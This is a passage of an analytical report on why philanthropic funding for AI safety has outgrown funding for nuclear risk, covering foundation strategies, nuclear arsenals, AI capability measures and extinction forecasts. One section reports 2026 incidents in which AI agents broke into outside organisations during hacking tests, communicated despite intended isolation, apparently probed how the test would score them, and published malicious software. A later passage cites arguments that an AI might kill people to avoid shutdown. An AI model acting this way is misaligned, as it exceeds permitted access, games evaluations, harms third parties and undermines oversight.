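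Unfamiliarity could also matter less directly, through accidents. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, yet it badly damaged the American nuclear power industry. Slovic and his co-authors suggested that people treat an accident as information about future trouble, and that an accident in a poorly understood technology carries more of it. They studied this idea with pairs of contrasting scenarios. They classed a collision between two jumbo jets that kills 600 people as low in information value, and a mysterious illness that kills ten workers in a genetic engineering laboratory as high.

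By the same logic, a minor AI failure could alarm donors more than a nuclear near miss would. This response may be reasonable, because a strange failure in a new technology teaches people more about what might happen next than another false alarm in a system with decades of them. It becomes a bias only if donors keep reacting strongly after such failures stop teaching them anything new, or ignore nuclear incidents that should also change their minds.

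### Getting used to nuclear weapons

Most of the evidence that people have got used to nuclear danger comes from those who work on it. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) describes a collaboration of five nuclear funders that aimed, among other things, to address the "fading salience" of nuclear weapons in political debate. The funders had a stake in the subject, but their worry fits Joan Rohlfing's account of a MacArthur board that knew less about nuclear weapons than earlier boards had.

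Some of the loss of attention followed a real improvement. According to Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026), the world had more than 56,000 nuclear weapons in 1981 and has about 12,000 today. A donor who worried less in 2010 than in 1981 may have been responding to that improvement rather than losing interest. Habituation would be the better explanation if concern had stayed low after the danger began to rise again.

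Interest hasn't stayed low in every group. In an interview for Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, Rachel Bronson, who ran the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported large growth in interest among readers under 35. These readers are too young to remember the Cold War, so nuclear war may be the new danger for them. But one publication's readers are a small and unusual sample, and they don't sit on foundation boards.

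In 2023, at least, donors put AI risk ahead of nuclear risk, while the public was more worried about nuclear weapons. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, about two-thirds of Americans were concerned that nuclear weapons could end the human race, and a little under half were concerned that AI could. Public worry about AI may have grown since then. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* cites a June 2025 Pew Research survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life. That question covers jobs, privacy and much else, so it can't show whether AI has overtaken nuclear war as a feared cause of catastrophe.

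### Programmes that end on schedule

A foundation can stop funding a subject even if no one fears it any less. When Julia Stasch took over the MacArthur Foundation in 2014, it had 18 programmes on its website. She wanted fewer, larger efforts with deadlines, and by the time she left in 2019 the foundation was closing 13 areas of work. Nuclear weapons became one of four Big Bets, all of which have now reached the end of their term.

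| Big Bet | Given by early 2024 | Recipients | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Challenges | $130.2M | 94 | 2023 |
| On Nigeria | $139.5M | 124 | 2024 |
| Criminal Justice | $323.1M | 127 | 2025 |
| Climate Solutions | $458.7M | 138 | 2026 |

John Palfrey, Stasch's successor, told Inside Philanthropy that a foundation must end programmes to "change with the times" and bring in different grantees. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *New Work*, the foundation won't reinstate a strategy that has ended, and new work can't be a direct extension of an old one. These rules require new subjects, so a proposal to continue the nuclear programme would fail however dangerous nuclear weapons had become.

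The pattern fits programme turnover better than a particular dislike of nuclear work. MacArthur gave its climate programme more than three times as much as its nuclear one and ended it too, though climate change remains a prominent and unsolved problem. The first three replacements were local news in 2024, then Native American self-determination and AI in 2025. If MacArthur had left nuclear risk because AI had displaced it, the foundation would probably not have started with local news.

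The schedule doesn't explain everything, because MacArthur had chosen to give nuclear work a deadline. The same reorganisation created a category called Enduring Commitments for subjects central to the foundation's identity, and after three decades of nuclear grants, MacArthur could have put nuclear weapons there. It kept its fellowships and its funding for Chicago, so its leaders were willing to support old subjects they considered part of that identity.

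Hewlett's nuclear programme is a better test, because a lack of results can't easily explain why it ended. The foundation began its Nuclear Security Initiative in 2008, when there seemed to be a political opening. A year earlier Henry Kissinger, George Shultz, Sam Nunn and William Perry, all senior figures in American foreign policy, had called for a world without nuclear weapons. Barack Obama then won the presidency and made nuclear security a priority. Hewlett extended the initiative in 2011 and made its last grants in 2014, having given $24.7 million in 128 grants.

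ORS Impact, the firm that later evaluated MacArthur's programme, credited the initiative with helping win US approval of New START. Hewlett paid for more advocacy, trained groups in communications, and supported the Ploughshares Fund as the campaign's coordinator. The initiative also contributed to a code of conduct for companies that sell nuclear reactors. Program officers judged that more than 80 per cent of grants had met their targets, but this figure relies on reports from grantees, who had reason to sound successful.

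Hewlett had always meant the initiative to be temporary but hadn't set an end date at the start. Other nuclear funders found the exit abrupt and complained that Hewlett had excluded them from the decision after years of close cooperation. People in the field thought meaningful progress had only just begun. A foundation that leaves a fairly successful programme at that point is guided more by its own schedule than by evidence about the problem.

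Time limits also have a reasonable defence, since they stop a foundation from funding the same organisations indefinitely and free money for problems that didn't exist when it set its priorities. But when several large funders in a small field use them, total funding for nuclear risk falls each time a term expires unless a new donor arrives, even though nobody decided that it should.

### What MacArthur and Hewlett fund now

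The details of MacArthur's AI grants suggest that the foundation did not switch directly from one global danger to another. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* lists eight grants totalling $10 million. The largest, at $2 million each, support the AI Now Institute's work on national security, a Brookings Institution programme on AI policy, and a forum on AI and social science at the London School of Economics. Smaller grants pay for journalism about AI, research on its economic effects, data tools for civil society and a dialogue on geopolitics.

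None of the eight descriptions mentions losing control of AI systems or people using AI to build weapons of mass destruction. The closest are the AI Now grant and the $1 million for New America's geopolitics dialogue. The descriptions of MacArthur's longer-term AI programmes don't mention these risks either. The MacArthur Foundation's *AI Opportunity* describes its new Big Bet as a programme on the economy and the workforce, with particular attention to young people in Chicago. The foundation is still developing the strategy. A separate programme promotes audits of AI systems and public oversight of the companies that build them, and is exploring AI's connection to national security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest*. Audits could reduce catastrophic risk, but the programme's stated concerns are accountability, fairness and harm to the public in areas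 such as healthcare and finance.

MacArthur is also one of ten foundations behind Humanity AI, a coalition that has promised $500 million over five years. MacArthur's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the coalition's priorities as democracy, education, culture, work and security, and gives driverless cars and automated credit decisions as examples of security problems. The coalition's first pooled grants, worth more than $18 million, went to groups working on subjects such as workers' rights and journalism. Almost none of this money would count as AI safety funding, and Manifund's list of AI safety funders includes neither MacArthur nor the coalition. Even if all $500 million counted, it would add about $100 million a year, less than a fifth of the 2025 total.

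Hewlett has moved closer to funding work on catastrophic risk. In July 2026 it announced an Emerging Technology and Security Initiative, which aims to give $100 million through 2031 for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The first grants included $2.5 million to the Hoover Institution at Stanford for a project to anticipate technological surprises. The programme will help defend power grids, water systems and hospitals against attacks that use AI, and support international rules for new technologies. It favours practical, near-term work, so it probably overlaps only partly with the grants in the AI safety total.

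Spread evenly, the new initiative's spending would be about $20 million a year, nearly six times the yearly average of Hewlett's nuclear programme. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) names the nuclear programme as one of the initiative's forerunners, but the money didn't pass directly from one to the other. Hewlett made its last nuclear grants twelve years before it announced the initiative, and in between it ran a decade-long cybersecurity programme. The foundation moved from nuclear weapons to cybersecurity, then to AI and two other technologies, each time choosing a newer security problem, as the turnover account predicts.

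Hewlett says it is acting now because governments and companies can still put safeguards in place before the technologies mature. This claim about tractability may be right, since people can change a design more easily before everyone depends on it. But a programme for emerging technologies excludes most nuclear projects by definition, so its staff never have to compare a grant on AI with one on, say, communication between nuclear powers in a crisis.

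These changes of subject are too small to explain much of the funding gap. MacArthur gave about $15 million a year to nuclear work and Hewlett about $3.5 million. Even if MacArthur gave its $10 million every year, and all of that and Hewlett's new $20 million a year counted as AI safety funding, the total swing would be under $50 million a year, or about 9 per cent of the 2025 gap.

### Funders that stayed in nuclear work

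Carnegie Corporation and Ploughshares never left the nuclear field. Ploughshares' founders created it because they agreed that nuclear weapons were the biggest problem, so it can't change subject without becoming a different organisation. It also raises much of its money from the public, and in November 2026 it was asking supporters for year-end gifts on the grounds that the nuclear era is growing more dangerous.

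Carnegie is a more informative case because it has many programmes and could have left the nuclear field. Nuclear risk was as old a subject for Carnegie as for MacArthur and Hewlett, but Carnegie treats nuclear security as a continuing field of work and has kept making grants. The Skoll Foundation, another general funder, told Inside Philanthropy in early 2024 that it had no plans to change its nuclear work. If foundations left because the hazard was old, these two should have left as well. The way each foundation organises its programmes explains the difference better.

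Carnegie, Ploughshares and Skoll had also joined MacArthur and Hewlett in trying to make the nuclear field feel new. Around 2015, according to N Square's *After Eight* (2023), the five created N Square to bring in people from technology, design and entertainment. They thought the field was "small, siloed, and shrinking" while the threat grew. N Square first gave small grants to projects that other funders might find too speculative, then turned to building a network. Its 122 fellows included game designers, film-makers and diplomats, and its partners included TED, the conference organisation.

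N Square was meant to last two years and survived for at least eight, so its founders evidently valued it. But its new people and methods didn't persuade a foundation whose rules required a new subject. Hewlett had stopped making nuclear grants by the time N Square started, MacArthur announced its exit in 2021, and in 2023 N Square still described the field's funding as constrained.

### The early years of AI safety

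The history of AI safety is the strongest evidence against the idea that donors fund AI risk because it is unfamiliar. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Within a few years it was warning that an AI system more capable than people could be disastrous if its goals were wrong. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied the same danger among others. Hardly any donors funded work on this danger in those years, when the idea was newest to them.

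For more than a decade the whole field of AI safety probably ran on a few million dollars a year at most. Nuclear risk, already more than 60 years old, received $29.8 million from foundations in 2013 by the Index's count. Large foundations interested in new subjects, including MacArthur and Hewlett, did not take up the warnings about advanced AI. Many people found the idea too speculative, so its strangeness may have put donors off. AI safety attracted large sums only after its supporters had spent years making the danger seem less strange.

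Someone who still favours the novelty explanation could reply that novelty depends on when a danger becomes visible to the public. Most people had never used a capable AI system before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a warning about one was abstract. This explanation fits the traditional foundations well, since Humanity AI and Hewlett's new initiative both came after 2022, when boards were reading about AI every day.

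The novelty explanation doesn't fit the donors who created the gap. AI safety funding had probably overtaken nuclear funding before ChatGPT was released, and the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were already making grants by then. Neither was a nuclear funder that had tired of the subject, and both kept giving as AI became more familiar.

Coefficient Giving's other grants also suggest that it isn't drawn mainly to new subjects. It gives heavily to malaria prevention, and malaria is one of the oldest diseases known. It also paid for most of the right-of-boom nuclear research that Founders Pledge identified. Coefficient came to AI through its method of comparing causes, and advisers in the effective altruism movement had begun to take AI risk seriously while the subject was still obscure.

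## Whether the risks themselves have grown

Donors may be responding to changes in the risks themselves. AI systems have become far more capable in the past few years, and if the danger from them grew faster than the danger of nuclear war, a widening gap in funding would be a sensible response. This explanation can be checked against dates. If it is right, a rise in danger from either AI or nuclear war should be followed by a rise in giving within a year or two, since foundations need time to plan budgets and choose grantees.

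Whether the risks have grown depends on which kind of danger donors have in mind. Harm already done is the easiest to count, and nuclear weapons have done far more of it than AI. They destroyed two cities in 1945, and according to the 2022 appeal to grantmakers in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, people are still dying of illnesses from nuclear tests. Present danger is the chance that today's weapons or AI systems cause a catastrophe this year. Expected danger is the chance in later years, as arsenals and AI systems change. AI safety donors mostly seem to act on expected danger, so they can put AI first without believing that current models could kill millions of people.

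### Nuclear danger since 2014

The world has fewer nuclear warheads than in 2014, but about as many are deployed with missiles and aircraft. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2014) estimated the total at 16,300. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (SIPRI, 2026) gives 12,187, a fall of a quarter. The total is falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. The number deployed was about 3,970 in 2014 and 4,012 in 2026. The number available for use rose by about 130 in 2025, though part of that increase comes from new information about Russia's forces.

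The political indicators are worse. In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Toma listed five factors that had increased nuclear risk since 2015: the invasion, the approaching end of New START, a possible war over Taiwan, Iran's nuclear programme and North Korea's growing arsenal.

She described Russia's threats during the invasion as the first credible ones by a superpower in decades. The war is now in its fifth year, and Russian drones have since entered the airspace of NATO countries. Russia has also fired conventionally armed Oreshnik missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads, at Ukraine, most recently in May 2026, and is building a base for the missile in Belarus. But Russia has not used a nuclear weapon, and SIPRI sees no sign of the large increase in its shorter-range nuclear weapons that the United States predicted in 2020.

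New START lapsed in February 2026 without a successor, as Toma had expected. Kristensen and Korda (2026) point out in *World nuclear forces* that the treaty's declarations had been a source of official data on the weapons Russia and the United States deploy. SIPRI expects both countries to deploy more warheads, Russia by fitting more to each missile and the United States partly by reloading empty launchers. Most of this danger is still only expected, since the two arsenals stayed about the same size in 2025.

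There has been no war over Taiwan, but China's arsenal has grown from 250 warheads in 2014 to about 620. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. China has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, but may now keep up to 34 warheads with its operational forces. Even if it had 1,000 warheads by 2030, its arsenal would be only about a quarter the size of the current American or Russian stockpile. Founders Pledge worries less about the number of warheads than about the rivalry it creates. Countries developed nuclear deterrence for two main opponents, and nobody knows how stable it would be with three.

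Toma's forecast was most accurate on Iran. She thought the 2015 nuclear deal was unlikely to be revived, and that Israel might attack Iran and draw in the United States. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second war began on 28 February 2026. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but talks on limiting Iran's nuclear activities have never started.

The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency still can't locate or verify 440.9 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium. Iran had enriched it to 60 per cent, far above the 2015 nuclear deal's limit of 3.67 per cent and not far below the 90 per cent normally used in weapons. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN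 nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). Without inspections, outsiders can't tell whether the attacks on Iran set its programme back or persuaded its leaders to build a weapon in secret.

North Korea had six to eight warheads in 2014. SIPRI now estimates that it has about 60, and enough material for at least 30 more. Russia may expand its help with North Korea's missiles, perhaps in return for the soldiers North Korea sent to fight in Ukraine.

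Other dangers have appeared since Toma wrote. India and Pakistan fought for 88 hours in May 2025, and India attacked air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, though both countries took steps to avoid escalation. President Trump has told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, but according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Nuclear Risks*, it isn't clear what the order means in practice. Together, these events make it likely that the chance of nuclear use has risen since 2014, but they don't show by how much.

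### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known summary of these dangers is the Doomsday Clock, which the magazine Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists created in 1947. Midnight stands for catastrophe, and a board of experts decides each year how close the hands should be to it. In January 2026 the board moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest they have ever been. It was the third move towards midnight in four years, according to The Weather Network's *Atomic scientists set 'Doomsday Clock' closer to midnight than ever* (2026).

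The board gave its reasons in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). On nuclear risk, it cited conflicts involving Russia, India, Pakistan and Iran, the arms race between the major powers, and the almost complete absence of talks about avoiding nuclear war. It also cited climate change, weaker public health systems, and research that could lead to "mirror life", synthetic organisms that might evade natural defences. On AI, it was concerned about military use, disinformation and help with designing new pathogens. The nuclear part of its case has become stronger since the Clock was set, because New START has expired and there has been a second war with Iran.

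The Doomsday Clock doesn't measure nuclear danger alone, and its four-second move doesn't correspond to any particular change in the probability of war. Still, it gave donors clear public warnings. If they had followed nuclear experts' judgement, they would have increased their nuclear giving.

### Nuclear giving before and after the invasion

Nuclear giving increased at first, by more than 80 per cent between 2016 and 2018 in the series that Manifold copied from the funding map. Some of the increase may come from how the map counts grants, and some may be a response to danger, since MacArthur put more money into protecting existing agreements after Trump's election. But MacArthur and Hewlett had both started their nuclear programmes because they saw an opportunity to make progress.

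Recorded funding for work on nuclear risk then fell by two-thirds between 2018 and 2021, when China and North Korea were already expanding their arsenals and the Iran deal was in trouble. If donors had been responding to the level of danger, their giving should not have fallen so far, even allowing for some late reporting.

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine changed what funders said about nuclear risk more than what they gave. In *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, Kalionzes and Schlater wrote about Russia's nuclear threats and its seizure of Ukrainian nuclear plants while they were closing the MacArthur Foundation's nuclear programme, and the foundation kept to its planned exit. Longview was still seeking funders for its nuclear programme ten months after the invasion, and the donors' consortium didn't form until 2025.

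The Manifold series ends in 2021, so it would not show a brief increase in 2022 or 2023. But the later estimates from Longview and Founders Pledge are both below Toma's earlier average, even before adjusting for inflation, so there is no sign of a lasting increase.

After the consortium's first call, Longview Philanthropy and its partners left about $63 million in promising proposals unfunded, equal to 11 per cent of what AI safety received in 2025. A shortage of good projects therefore can't explain the funding gap.

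Greater danger may even discourage donors. Inside Philanthropy's *The World Is Getting More Dangerous* asked in 2018 why peace and security work wasn't attracting more money. Toma replied that results take years, which discourages funders who want quick success stories. The invasion made this worse, because it raised the risk of nuclear war while halting much of the diplomacy through which grantees hoped to reduce it. In effective altruists' formula, importance rose and tractability fell. A donor using that formula could consistently cut nuclear grants if tractability fell by more than importance rose, but the decision would then depend on more than the level of danger.

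### AI capabilities and incidents

For AI, one of the clearest measures of change is the "time horizon" used by METR, a research group that tests advanced models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long the task would take a skilled person. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 214 minutes. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent models' scores by up to 20 per cent.

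Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, about 200 times the figure for GPT-4 roughly three years earlier. METR estimated that the newer Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks of at least 16 hours, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the Opus figure is the better one to use.

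Being able to do longer tasks doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous, since one that can work on software for 12 hours could help a company fix security flaws or help a criminal exploit them. The incidents of 2026 are more direct evidence, because AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) entered external computer systems without permission.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

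Anthropic disclosed similar incidents later that month. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

These incidents did little harm compared with a war, and human mistakes contributed to some of them. They matter more as evidence of how much danger to expect. Researchers had long warned that capable AI systems might do harmful things in pursuit of goals nobody intended, and in 2026 companies saw real examples outside their own networks.

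### AI safety giving over the same years

Few AI safety funders publish a total for every year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does, and its giving doesn't follow METR's measurements closely, since it fell in 2025 as models kept improving. The Long-Term Future Fund's recorded giving also fell sharply that year, and its managers closed it in August 2026, partly because certain kinds of grant were difficult to make. But Longview's AI giving more than doubled in 2025.

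| Year | Nuclear events | Nuclear giving | AI events | AI safety giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | MacArthur announces its exit | $27.2M | – | Survival and Flourishing Fund: about $11M a year, 2019–2022 |
| 2022 | Russia invades Ukraine | No yearly count | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | As for 2021 |
| 2023 | MacArthur's last planned grants | No yearly count | GPT-4: 3.5 minutes | Survival and Flourishing Fund: $33M |
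| 2024 | War in Ukraine continues | $30M–$45M | – | Survival and Flourishing Fund: $41M |
| 2025 | India–Pakistan fighting; strikes on Iran | $30M–$45M | GPT-5: 214 minutes | Survival and Flourishing Fund: $35M; all listed funders: $566M |
| 2026 | New START expires; war with Iran | $30M–$45M | Claude Opus 4.6: 12 hours; agents enter outside systems | Survival and Flourishing Fund: $64M; all listed funders: about $1,850M expected |

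Recorded funding grew less from 2025 to 2026 than the funders' plans suggest. Coefficient's $1 billion plan overstates the growth because it covers more than AI. Manifund found that three large awards, to Resolution, Redwood Research and a new institute, were missing from Coefficient's public lists. Including them, the recorded total for 2026 was about $527 million by October, about 29 per cent more than the lists showed for all of 2025. Manifund's own platform had moved $7.05 million by 1 November, compared with $6 million in all of 2025.

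The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving rose by more than 80 per cent, almost entirely because of one new donor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had been the fund's donor. Dustin Moskovitz, who is also Coefficient's main donor, joined him for the main 2026 round and gave about $29 million. Tallinn gave about $34 million, almost the same as the fund's recommendations the year before.

Some of the money seems to have followed the incidents. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected its main round to distribute $14 million to $28 million, but in September it recommended about $63 million. Organisers of the first Lightcone Commons round expected $15 million to $25 million in July and now expect about $45 million. Tallinn has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for inspections between AI companies. The inspections would look for risks such as an AI system escaping the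 isolated environment where its developers test it, which is similar to what happened in July.

Other large commitments came too early to be a response to the July attack on Hugging Face. The OpenAI Foundation was already preparing its AI grants in June. More importantly, AI safety funding had probably overtaken nuclear funding by 2021, before GPT-4 existed. Donors at that stage had few incidents to point to and were acting on arguments about what future AI systems might do.

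### What the dates can explain

Giving to AI safety has broadly grown as the danger from AI has grown, though not every funder's giving has followed that pattern from year to year. Nuclear giving has not tracked the danger, since it fell before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and saw no lasting increase afterward. Growing danger can therefore explain only part of the gap.

Both risks may have grown since 2014, and AI risk may have grown much more. That could explain the funding gap if donors with limited budgets had moved money from nuclear work to AI risk, but few of the donors who left nuclear work did. MacArthur and Hewlett have mostly funded other AI concerns, and their grants are small compared with the gap. The donors behind the growth in AI safety could have afforded to fund both causes, since the unfunded nuclear proposals would have cost so little by comparison.

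The two dangers are also hard to separate, because AI could make nuclear war more likely. Kristensen and Korda report that AI already contributes to many of the systems that nuclear-armed states use to command and communicate with their forces, though they assume it is used mainly for support tasks such as maintenance and training. Toma cites a concern of Carl Robichaud, who runs Longview's nuclear programme, that after a nuclear war, frightened governments might rely on AI in ways that increase the chance of losing control of it. A donor who fears advanced AI therefore has an extra reason to fund nuclear work.

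Even where danger and giving rose together, it's hard to tell whether the danger caused the increase in giving. The AI boom paid for more capable models and also made some AI safety donors richer. Giving could have grown because of the danger, the wealth or both, and the yearly totals would look much the same.

Funders that avoid AI money make it partly possible to separate the effect of concern about AI from the effect of AI wealth. The Astralis Foundation takes no donations from major AI companies or their employees, yet it had raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August. That suggests concern about AI can raise money without AI companies' wealth, though some of Astralis's donors may have profited from the boom through their investments. Nuclear danger also rose, but it did not make the field's donors richer, and their giving did not keep up. Nuclear diplomacy was also failing in those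 years, however, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in funding was due to wealth.

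## Higher published estimates of extinction risk from AI

A donor can rank dangers by multiplying the probability of each by the harm it would do. A 1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people has an expected toll of 1 million deaths, the same as a 10 per cent chance of one that kills 10 million. The best-known published estimates of the probability of human extinction are much higher for AI than for nuclear war. These estimates could lead donors to fund AI safety even if they think nuclear war is more likely than an AI disaster.

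Some donors give extinction more weight because they count the loss of future generations. Counting only people alive today, the death of all 8 billion is ten times as bad as the death of 800 million. The difference is much larger for donors who also count future generations, because a world that loses a tenth of its people can recover, while extinction also prevents anyone from being born later. These donors will care more about a small chance of extinction than about a much larger chance of a war that leaves most people alive.

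If the published estimates caused the funding gap, the large AI grants should have come after them, and the donors most concerned with extinction should favour AI most strongly.

### Toby Ord's estimates

The most quoted figures come from *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. Ord estimated the chance that the next century will bring an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. He put the risk at about 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI, whose goals conflict with human interests, and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. His total for all dangers was 1 in 6, so AI accounts for more than half of it.

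Ord began his AI estimate with what he took to be the overall view of experts, that there is about a 1 in 2 chance of AI agents outperforming people at almost every task within the century. His final figure implies that if such agents arrive, the chance of a permanent disaster is about 1 in 5. The 1 in 5 figure is a judgement, and Ord acknowledged that the evidence and arguments were far from conclusive.

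Ord reviewed the history of nuclear close calls and considered the famine that a war could cause, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*. His figure for nuclear war is low mainly because he expects people to survive. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, he said there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction. He also said that nuclear risk had risen since he wrote *The Precipice*, and he described the loss of MacArthur's money as a funding collapse.

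Ord thought each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if he had overestimated the risk from AI and underestimated the risk from nuclear war by that much, AI would still be about 11 times as dangerous. That is just below the 12 to 19 times needed to justify the funding gap on importance alone.

The error could be larger. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* criticizes Ord for never stating precisely what counts as unaligned AI, and questions whether his figures imply too much precision. An estimate as high as 1 in 10 could be a hundred times too high but not a hundred times too low.

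Other writers' estimates vary enormously. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists one by Fodor that is 20,000 times lower than Ord's, and one that Joseph Carlsmith worked out in steps. Carlsmith gave a 65 per cent chance that people will be able to build powerful AI systems that plan and act by 2070, and an 80 per cent chance that they will have strong incentives to do so. He then gave a 40 per cent chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and a 65 per cent chance that some of the dangerous ones will seek power in ways that do enormous damage. Multiplied together, these come to about 14 per cent. He put the chance that humanity is permanently defeated at 5 per cent, because such damage need not lead to that.

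### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord's and Carlsmith's figures are each one person's judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better estimates from a group by running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October. It published the results in 2023. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods.

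Rewarding accuracy was difficult because no one could be paid for a correct forecast of extinction. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and the people who predicted the others best earned more. The institute also gave prizes for well-argued written explanations. The tournament had four stages, in which participants worked in teams, compared arguments and could revise their forecasts.

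The participants considered catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10 per cent of people within five years, and extinction, meaning a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, which Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reported in separate articles on AI and nuclear weapons.

| Outcome by 2100 | Forecasters | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 4% |
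| Catastrophe | Domain experts | 12% | 8% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Extinction | Domain experts | 3% | 0.55% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Domain experts thought AI was more likely to cause either. The superforecasters judged both dangers, while about 30 AI specialists judged AI and 13 nuclear specialists judged nuclear weapons. The experts' answers are therefore less useful for ranking the two, because the comparison could be misleading if specialists tend to overrate the danger they study by different amounts.

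The order reverses for extinction because forecasters thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than a nuclear one to go on to kill everyone. Dividing the superforecasters' medians for extinction by those for catastrophe suggests that about 18 per cent of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with less than 2 per cent of nuclear ones. Many participants thought that even killing a tenth of humanity with nuclear weapons would take many strikes on cities or a severe disruption of the climate. A war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and people on remote Pacific islands or in the Arctic would be unlikely targets.

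Participants who worried about AI argued that an AI system might cause human extinction by attacking people to stop them shutting it down, using up resources they need, or making the planet uninhabitable while pursuing another goal. Sceptics replied that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, and that an AI system would gain little from hunting down people in remote places.

### What the reversal means for a donor

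Which risk is greater on the superforecasters' estimates depends on what a donor counts. If a catastrophe short of extinction kills a tenth of 8 billion people, the smallest toll that qualifies, their medians imply about 37 million expected deaths from nuclear weapons and 44 million from AI. If it kills a fifth, they imply about 69 million from nuclear weapons and 58 million from AI. Expected deaths from nuclear weapons are higher once the average toll of such a catastrophe passes about 14 per cent of humanity. These figures are rough, because medians can't strictly be subtracted, but they give a donor who counts only living people no clear reason to prefer either cause.

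A donor who also counts future generations should give extinction much more weight, which puts AI ahead by about five to one. That is less than half of the 12-fold advantage needed to justify the funding gap. Ord's hundredfold difference would be enough, so to justify the whole gap with published estimates of importance, a donor has to trust Ord over the superforecasters. Otherwise, the donor has to believe that AI work is also more tractable.

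The ranking also depends on how far ahead a donor looks. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 at 0.5 per cent and of an AI catastrophe at 0.01 per cent. They thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, though both chances were tiny. They considered AI the more likely cause of extinction only in their forecasts for 2050 and 2100.

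The institute also asked participants how they would spend an extra $10,000, and both groups gave AI the largest share. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes, superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share in the final survey, with AI second. Hadshar attributes this to their view that AI was underfunded in 2022, while nuclear risk deserved more in total. Private donors now give AI safety far more than nuclear work, so the same people might divide the extra $10,000 differently today.

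### Doubts about the forecasts

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compared the tournament's results with those of Metaculus, a forecasting website. Between summer 2022 and mid-2023, Metaculus users raised their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe from 6 to 15 per cent. If superforecasters had raised theirs by the same factor, they would have reached about 5 per cent, slightly above their 4 per cent for nuclear weapons.

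The participants' forecasts may not have changed much. The institute contacted a few participants in May 2023, and most didn't want to change their forecasts. Alexander pointed out that most participants already expected AI to match human abilities by 2100, so learning that this might happen sooner would not necessarily change their view of the danger. He had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33 per cent, and said the tournament persuaded him to lower it only to between 20 and 25 per cent.

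Later evidence suggests that the superforecasters underestimated AI's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) checked the 38 questions whose answers were known. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and domain experts 8.6 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, while the experts gave them 24.6 per cent.

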